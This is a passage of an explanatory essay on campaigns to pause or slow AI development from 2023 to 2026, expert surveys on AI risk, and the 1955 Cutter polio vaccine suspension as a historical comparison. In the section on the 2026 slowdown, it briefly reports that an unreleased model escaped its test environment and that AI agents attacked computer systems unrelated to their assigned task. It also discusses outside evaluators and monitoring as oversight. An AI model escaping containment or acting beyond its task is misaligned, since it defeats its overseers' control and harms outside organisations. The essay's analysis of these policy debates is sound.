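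The statement made public consent a condition because safety was only part of the objection. Scientific evidence that people can control superintelligence would not show that they want it. A system that worked exactly as its owners intended could still leave most workers without a livelihood or concentrate power in one company. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, complained in the press release that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The 2023 signatories had made a similar complaint about unelected technology leaders but had not made public consent a condition for ending the pause. The statement does not specify which country's public must agree or how to measure agreement.

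The institute published its own poll as evidence that the public had not consented. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed from 29 September to 5 October 2025 said superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts undecided respondents as opponents.

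### The researchers who refused

In April 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, held an online discussion to argue against the pause. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research. He also thought it was too early to write safety rules for human-level AI because nobody had a design for it, just as engineers could not have made jet airliners safe before inventing them. Ng said that better models would help people in education and health care. He added that only governments could enforce a pause, and that it would be terrible policy for them to stop a technology they did not understand.

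The Future of Life Institute answered that the pause would affect only the largest training runs at a handful of companies, which regulators could identify by the amount of computation used. It also pointed out that biologists had halted some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they agreed on rules. It told people who thought human-level AI was hype that no law of nature ruled it out and that many leading scientists thought it achievable. This does not fully answer LeCun, who also thought human-level AI was achievable but much further off. His comparison with aircraft is persuasive if engineers will have time to improve an early, weak version, but less so if the first dangerous system could do irreversible damage.

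Critics also warned that other countries would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that. This was a reasonable defense of the pause, but it does not support the 2025 ban, because rivals could catch up during a prohibition lasting decades. A ban that long would need the agreement of every country able to build superintelligence.

Other critics thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already doing. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the first work cited in the letter's notes, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They criticised the letter for dwelling on imagined future minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They called instead for rules on transparency and accountability.

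The institute said it was also concerned about present harms, and cited its support for the European Union's AI Act. The letter's other proposals included liability for harm and ways of labelling AI-generated content, which would help with some of the critics' complaints. But most of the attention went to the proposed pause in training, which would have left every existing product in use.

### What weight the warnings deserve

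The three Turing Award winners differ widely on the chance of catastrophe from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate as 20%, Hinton's as 10–20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%. Bengio's figure is more than 2,000 times LeCun's. Some of the people listed had different catastrophes in mind, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Relying on the most eminent expert therefore does not resolve the disagreement, and a letter shows only how many people agreed to sign it.

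Surveys give a better idea of opinion in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing to China does not explain why so few chose slower progress. Researchers were much less inclined to slow AI than the American public was. But the "current speed" was that of 2023, and someone content with it then might find the pace of 2026 too fast.

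A later survey suggests less enthusiasm for speed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 researchers who responded in June and July 2024. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). This is consistent with the earlier result, because someone who opposes developing AI as quickly as possible may still be happy with the present pace.

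The two surveys' findings on extinction differ more sharply but may be compatible, since people can think extinction possible and still worry more about something more likely. The respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked about the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most, only 3% gave answers about existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use. Adding related answers, which the survey filed under alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment, brings the 3% to at most 12%.

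The numerical estimates of extinction risk are not reliable. Another group of respondents, asked only about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, gave a higher median of 10%, although a narrower danger cannot be more likely than the wider one that includes it. Researchers who build AI are also not trained forecasters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the 2023 survey, cite a study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Experts can also underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 33% on a test of hard programming tasks by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2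 reached that score on one set of the tasks soon after the survey closed.

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and they may differ from those who did not. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to be heard. O'Donovan and colleagues, whose own survey had a response rate of only about 8%, object that the 2023 survey was run by an organisation focused on existential risk and was worded as if researchers could predict the future. Only about one in ten respondents to the 2023 survey had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that activists did not dominate the sample.

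It is also unclear whether the opinions of people who know more about AI safety should count for more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. They may be complacent because they have not studied the arguments, or people who were already worried may be more likely to study them.

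Researchers deserve most weight on technical questions close to their own work, where they also agree more. In the 2023 survey, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. These answers support the signatories' claim that developers do not understand their systems well enough, but a government could respond by paying for more safety research without slowing AI development. A halt has less support among researchers. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports on a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Most respondents either did not support halting research on artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at most tasks) or thought a halt unenforceable.

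A warning can justify precautions even when most experts do not share it. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about one chance in 260, and no regulator would let an airliner carry passengers at those odds. But the size of a danger does not show that a delay would reduce it, and few of the survey questions covered that. The effect of the disagreement depends on which side has to prove its case. The 2025 statement would keep superintelligence banned for as long as scientists disagreed about its safety, but a government that needed agreement on the danger before acting would let the companies continue on the same evidence.

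## The 2026 call to slow down by the heads of AI companies

No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis did not sign the 2025 statement. On 12 September 2026, those three and Elon Musk publicly agreed within nine hours that AI development should slow down. They asked for less than the earlier signatories had, since companies would keep training new models but improve them more slowly.

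### From a resignation to an agreement

The companies had been moving towards this position all summer. In early June Anthropic called for development to slow or stop for a time, and in late July Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

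On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon explained on X why he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

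Members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m. Musk had signed the 2023 letter before starting his own AI company. Hassabis was the most guarded, writing that the details "need working through" but that the direction was correct. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had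 too much safety work to do.

The four had reasons besides safety to speak when they did. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Anthropic was also a major customer of Musk's data centres.

### Why Amodei wanted more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. If each model helps companies build a better one sooner, they have less time to check each one, and Amodei feared that AI could improve faster than their ability to understand and control it.

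His other reason was an incident in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, attacked computer systems unrelated to the task OpenAI had given them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat the problem as OpenAI's alone, because milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

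Neither reason would justify a delay unless people could do something useful with it, which is why Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception, so trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do show the faults that worry researchers, so researchers can now study those faults. Amodei thought that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

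That is a good explanation of what would be different once the extra time ran out, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the 2023 letter. The letter's signatories wanted the time for shared safety rules and outside auditors as well as for research. Companies and governments could have started training auditors and drafting a law in 2023 without a deceptive model, and they might have had both ready by 2026.

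Amodei supports slowing down even though he is optimistic about technology. He wrote that AI could be "the latest in a long line of technological miracles" and could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He shares much of Andreessen's view of the past, but disagrees with him about how large the danger is and what people can do about it in a year or two. If AI could cure most diseases within a decade, a year's delay could mean many deaths, so his case for slowing down depends on the danger being large. His position is still consistent, because someone can believe that technology has made life better without believing that the next technology should be built as fast as possible.

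Altman said that AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports. He thought that monitoring models and writing safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use, would be well worth the significant costs.

### The three steps and their limit

Amodei's first proposed step was to place outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei named METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, as a suitable evaluator and immediately committed Anthropic to the step. Altman promised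 the same for OpenAI. Evaluators would let companies verify one another's promises, though they would not slow development by themselves. Without them, a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman thought OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for a new law or an exemption.

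The third step was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. He thought slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise give up little strategic advantage and might make everyone much safer.

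Until China agrees, Amodei's plan allows only a limited slowdown. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as the lead American companies hold, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". He wanted an extra year or two, but others put the American lead at a few months, so the first two steps could provide only part of that time unless the United States lengthened its lead. On the same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Amodei's plan depends heavily on such controls, because they would hold China back while American companies took more care.

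### The China objection

President Trump rejected the call the next day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and he said he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could put up guardrails, but said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, promoted the argument that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

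The objection is serious because Amodei accepts most of it. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the world might get the same dangerous systems a little later, from a government less open to criticism. The United States would then have gained some months for safety research but lost control over how anyone used the systems.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies to this objection that the American lead in computing power matters more than the lead in research. The United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times China's computing power for AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. American companies could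 therefore lose some of their research lead and still be able to regain it. Even if its models were no better than China's, the United States could run about nine times as many of them in its economy and armed forces.

Parrack adds that China could erase a lead of a few months at once by stealing a model, and that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. Slower development would give them time to improve their security. OpenAI has also lost weeks to months through haste, which led to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. These points make the risks of slowing down look acceptable, but the argument depends on export controls continuing to work. It would also be weaker if China pooled its computing power and American companies, as rivals, could not.

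In another reply, *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that the American government still controlled it.

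Some technology leaders objected to the call on other grounds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who is more optimistic about AI's future, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News reports that some executives resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), an investor's newsletter that sided with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that he had dissented two days before the essay. Companies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, as OpenAI's cancelled release suggests, but some of the damage falls on others. According to Parrack, OpenAI had to notify more than 100 outside organisations that its agents had misbehaved, and those organisations had not chosen to take part in a test.

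### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's essay argued for stopping open source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

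There are reasons to be suspicious of the call. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down, and a general slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. Large companies can also afford tests and audits that might ruin a small one. But Sacks is asking one or two companies to do what Amodei says works only if all of them do it. A company may refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, just as a factory owner may want a pollution law but refuse to be the only one paying for filters.

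Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, objects instead to the industry setting its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere, but he says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He also observes that Amodei was worried enough to ask the whole industry to slow down but did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

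Karpf's most detailed criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Pay is another problem, since Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees they work beside earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf thinks the evaluators will probably end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, than like modern bank supervisors. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, hold AI companies liable for harm.

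Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Karpf wants rules that the companies did not write. Karpf has the stronger argument about enforcement, because a voluntary promise is least reliable when keeping it becomes expensive. However, that is a reason to give evaluators legal powers rather than to do without evaluators.

### Demands for a halt

Other critics thought the company heads had asked for too little. On 3 September, Bernie Sanders proposed a ban that would halt advanced AI development instead of slowing it.

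The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause for almost the same reason that Amodei rejects one, which is that the American lead over China is short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead. Amodei concludes that the United States can slow down only a little, while Lifland concludes that it needs a deal with China and should pause AI research now to gain time and show that it is serious. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei's plan might be enough if the problem takes a year or two to solve, but if it takes a decade, the United States could not slow down for long enough and still stay ahead of an unrestrained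 China.

### The Accord, the evaluators and the November essay

Although Trump had dismissed the fears about AI, the White House later drew up an Accord on Super Intelligence, and the heads of AI companies signed it. Amodei noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the Accord advocated measures like Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. An evaluator can confirm that a company follows its safety procedures even if the company has not slowed down, so a company could sign the Accord and still reject pacing. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small start on Amodei's third step.

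Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn, as Amodei had promised. It did so voluntarily, and Karpf cites a complaint by the writer SE Gyges that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress make such steps compulsory. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The government would be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

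This partly answers the charge of capture, because a government with the power to stop Anthropic's own training runs could do the company great harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz is less impressed by Anthropic's general strategy of leading the industry to raise its standards. He objects that staying in front encourages everybody else to race towards superintelligence too, and that the standards are still far too low.

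On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a December newsletter, Parekh points out that it includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January, but any bill would still need the president's signature.

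### Whether development slowed

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed one pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how much difference such steps would make. The answers are medians from a wide range of possible outcomes:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
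|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures assume that companies apply the waiting period to every improvement in their models, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. Even the longer waiting period falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The power to block unsafe models could add to the delay, but only if an agency used it.

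It is harder to judge whether the companies as a whole slowed down. Slower research might take months to affect a finished product, and Altman's version of pacing is difficult to check because progress can be very fast and still be slower than it would otherwise have been.

The clearest interruptions were at OpenAI, which paused training its most capable models again in September and cancelled a release. OpenAI had to take these steps because its own models misbehaved, so they are poor evidence that the companies were slowing down together.

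## Vaccines and the rise in life expectancy

Opponents of slowing AI, such as Schlott, can point to two centuries of longer lives, fewer child deaths and falling poverty. These gains are real and very large, but it is much harder to say how much of them technology produced, except for a few inventions, such as vaccines, for which researchers have estimated the number of lives saved.

### Two centuries of gains

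In 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, according to Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics. Even in the best-off countries, a third did. In 2024, about 4.9 million children under five died, according to *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), a World Health Organization release on new United Nations estimates. *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, INED, implies about 133 million births a year, so a little under 4% of children now die before five. Annual deaths have more than halved since 2000, but progress has been much slower since 2015.

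Average life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025). The 1900 figure does not mean that adults usually died at 32, because deaths in early childhood pull the average down. If four in ten children died at about age one and everyone else lived to 55, the average would be 33. Saving small children therefore raises life expectancy a great deal, but life expectancy also rose at every other age.

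The figures for poverty are less certain. Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, estimates how many people could not afford basic necessities. From 1820 until about 1955, more than half of humanity could not. The share took until 2001 to halve, and then only 13 more years to halve again. The estimates since 1981 come from household surveys, while earlier ones are reconstructed from average incomes and inequality (Our World in Data, *Share of population living in extreme poverty*, 2023).

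Researchers also disagree about how to measure extreme poverty. By the World Bank's measure, the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from 43% in 1981 to under 10%. Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan, in *New data on global poverty*, object that $1.90 does not buy the same necessities everywhere, so someone above the line may still go without. Their objection affects estimates of the size and timing of the recent fall more than the contrast with 1820. The fall may not continue. Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty in brief* warns that hundreds of millions of people will stay extremely poor unless the poorest economies start to grow.

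### Dividing the credit

These totals reflect everything that changed in two hundred years, including but not limited to technology. Cities built sewers, governments set up health services, and more parents learned to read. Some of these changes used new inventions, such as water pumps, but towns also needed tax revenue to run them.

Inventing a vaccine does not ensure that people receive it. In 1974 fewer than 5% of the world's infants received the full course against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, although vaccination was already common in Europe and North America. Poor countries lacked money, clinics and organisation. Governments can also reverse gains in life expectancy even when no technology is lost, as China's did when the famine of the Great Leap Forward cut life expectancy sharply.

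The same problem arises with incomes. Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty* shows that poverty fell in every world region as the region's economy grew. Better technology is one cause of growth, but so are schooling, trade and competent government. Economists still argue about how soon industrial machinery raised British workers' wages.

Causes overlap, so even perfect records would not give each one a single correct share. Suppose a disease would kill 100 children a year in some district. A vaccine prevents half of the deaths and better hospital care prevents half of the rest, so 25 children die. Without either one of these measures, 50 would have died, so each appears to have saved 25 lives. But together they saved 75, because either one alone would have saved the other 25 children. An estimate of what a technology achieved therefore depends on which other improvements the researchers assume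 people would have had.

### How many lives vaccines saved

The fullest estimate of the deaths vaccines have prevented is in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), published in The Lancet for the fiftieth anniversary of WHO's global immunisation programme. It estimates that vaccination against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths between June 1974 and May 2024. Of these, 146 million were among children under five, including 101 million babies under one. Measles vaccine alone prevented 94 million of the deaths.

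Deaths prevented by vaccines cannot be counted directly, so the researchers estimated them by combining 22 models. For measles and polio, they simulated how the disease would have spread in each of 194 countries. For most of the other diseases, they used existing models that covered up to 110 countries from 2000 onwards, and extended the results to other countries and earlier years with statistical methods. For diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and tuberculosis, they worked backwards from estimates of actual deaths. As a simplified example, suppose vaccination protected 80% of a country's children and 1,000 children still died of tetanus. Those deaths all occurred among the unprotected fifth, so about 5,000 children would have died without the vaccine.

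The counterfactual is a world in which nobody received these vaccines after 1974 but everything else happened as it did. Nutrition and medical care still improve in that world, so a child who catches measles in 2010 is less likely to die of it than one who catches it in 1980. The researchers therefore don't credit vaccines with lives that better food or treatment would have saved anyway. The counterfactual also leaves out what people would have done to make up for having no vaccines, such as isolating the sick more strictly or spending the vaccine money on other care, which may make the estimate too high.

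The estimate is probably too low in other respects. The researchers left out vaccines against COVID-19, influenza and the virus that causes cervical cancer. They also assumed that smallpox would have disappeared with or without vaccination, which excludes the large benefit of eradicating it. Data for the early years were limited. Where a poorer country had no record of vaccinations before 1980, the researchers assumed that vaccination rose steadily from zero in 1974 to its 1980 level. They could not give a meaningful margin of error for the total.

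WHO paid for the study and employs six of its 21 authors, but other estimates are of a similar size. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* puts the number of deaths prevented in 98 low-income and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2019 at 37 million (range 30 to 48 million). Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues (2021), in *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*, give 50 million for vaccinations in the same years, partly because they include deaths that those vaccinations will prevent later. Neither study covers tetanus, whooping cough or tuberculosis, which account for a third of the 154 million. All three studies use some of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

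Shattock and colleagues also attribute 40% of the fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccination. The world's infant death rate fell from around 10% to under 3%, according to Our World in Data's *Vaccines have saved 150 million children over the last 50 years*, so vaccines were responsible for roughly three percentage points of a seven-point fall. Vaccination's share ranged from 52% in WHO's African region to 21% in its Western Pacific region. The researchers estimate that no other single health measure contributed as much. Better nutrition, care around birth and clean water account for much of the rest of the fall.

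### What a year's delay would have cost

The 154 million deaths prevented over fifty years average about 3.1 million a year, more than the population of Chicago. This puts a number on Andreessen's argument about delay. But it is only a rough guide to how many more people would have died if the programme had been delayed by a year, because it started small and grew.

Imagine a five-year programme that saves one million lives in its first year, two million in its second and so on. It saves three million a year on average. The table shows what happens over the same five years if it starts a year late.

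| Lives saved (millions) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year late and always a year behind | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| A year late, then catches up | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The delay causes five million extra deaths if the programme stays a year behind and one million if it catches up at once, so the average of three million is wrong in both cases.

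The real programme also began slowly. *The World of Immunization* reports that by 1980 only about 20% of the world's infants had received three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 5% in the poorest countries. By 2019 the global figure was 86%. A one-year delay in 1975 would have caused relatively few deaths if governments had then caught up, but a great many if every later expansion had also come a year late. Timing also mattered because the yearly benefit of measles vaccine peaked while countries were first expanding its use, since children later became less likely to die of measles for other reasons.

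Interrupting an established vaccination programme can harm more than the children who miss their vaccines, because vaccinated children also protect others by not passing the disease on. Shattock and colleagues link a worldwide resurgence of large measles outbreaks to the fall in vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The yearly average also combines 14 diseases, while a regulator usually delays one product. Measles vaccine prevented an average of about 1.9 million deaths a year and polio vaccine about 32,000, although polio vaccine also spared many more people from paralysis. The harm from delaying a new vaccine for further tests therefore has to be estimated for that vaccine alone. The longest delay in this history came mainly from a failure to pay for and organise supply, not from caution. Children in poor countries waited years for vaccines that children in rich countries already had.

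### The Cutter incident

In 1955 the American government briefly stopped a vaccination campaign against polio, a viral disease that can paralyse or kill. The campaign used Jonas Salk's vaccine, which contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. There were early signs that killing the virus reliably was difficult. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) states that four of the first six batches made for a large trial in 1954 failed safety tests because they contained live virus. The organisers postponed the trial by four weeks and used no vaccine until three separate laboratories had tested it. The trial then went well, using vaccine from the companies Parke Davis and Eli Lilly.

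On 12 April 1955 the scientist who had analysed the trial announced the results, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day. One was Cutter Laboratories of California, whose vaccine the trial had not used. The rule requiring tests by three laboratories no longer applied. Government scientists cleared most batches by reading the manufacturers' records and finished their own sensitive tests for live virus on only about half of them.

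On 25 April the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after an injection of Cutter's vaccine. Five more cases were reported from California the next day. On 27 April, 15 days after the vaccine went on sale, the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked Cutter to recall all of its vaccine. Within an hour the company had notified all its distributors.

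Investigators soon had strong evidence that Cutter's vaccine was causing polio. Within a month of injection, 17 in every 100,000 people who received it developed polio, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 of the nearly five million who received other companies' vaccine. In 43 of the 55 paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb. Cases also appeared in Idaho, where no other polio was circulating.

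Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis*, counted 204 polio cases by October, from about 405,000 injections. Of these, 158 were paralytic and 11 people died. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine. Another 105 were relatives of vaccinated people and 20 were other contacts, so most had caught the virus from somebody else. Later reviews raised the total to about 260 cases, and an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 children had mild infections.

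At first the government's advisers unanimously recommended continuing with the other companies' vaccine. They became more cautious in early May, when the manufacturers shared details of their failed batches. Until then each company had submitted records only for batches it wanted to sell, so officials could not see how often the formaldehyde had left live virus behind. Treanor (2006) notes in *The Cutter Incident*, a book review, that the manufacturers themselves did not completely understand the process.

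On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination while scientists inspected the factories one by one. They cleared vaccine from Parke Davis on 13 May, from Eli Lilly on 15 May, and from Wyeth and Pitman-Moore on 1 June. New rules adopted at the end of May required manufacturers to take samples more consistently and run more tests, including one on the finished bottles. The government made its standards compulsory, set up a separate division to enforce them, and assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers' plants. Amodei now wants a somewhat similar arrangement, with evaluators inside AI companies.

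Polio then declined steeply. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, a retrospective on the government's investigation, dates the end of new American cases to 1979, when natural transmission in the country stopped. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* recounts that an oral vaccine licensed in 1961 replaced Salk's, so the two vaccines share the credit.

### Why the suspension was short and useful

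Investigators knew within weeks what had gone wrong, because the harm appeared quickly and they could compare manufacturers. Paralysis usually began one to two weeks after an injection, and records showed which company's vaccine each child had received. If the illness had taken ten years to develop, millions of children might have received bad vaccine before anyone noticed. And if every company had made the same mistake, investigators would have found it harder to tell the vaccine's effects from an ordinary polio season.

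Laboratories could also test for the fault by adding vaccine to living cells and checking whether any virus grew. A small sample could miss a little live virus, but they could improve the test by taking larger samples and testing at more stages. The test gave the suspension a clear end, because a company could resume when its vaccine and records passed. Without such a test, officials would have had to choose between accepting an unknown risk and keeping a valuable vaccine off the market indefinitely.

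The Public Health Service could both stop and restart the vaccine's distribution. Formally, the Surgeon General only requested the recall and recommended the suspension, but manufacturers needed the service's approval to sell each batch, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. The service cleared one company at a time, so safe supplies could return without waiting for the slowest manufacturer. It also helped that only six companies made the vaccine.

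The suspension still caused harm. The government released about 1.8 million doses in the six weeks after the new rules, down from about 9 million in the six weeks before. Part of the shortage fell in early summer, when polio was becoming more common, and some children probably caught the disease while waiting for the vaccine. Nobody appears to have counted them, so the lives lost to the delay can't be compared exactly with those saved by the safer vaccine.

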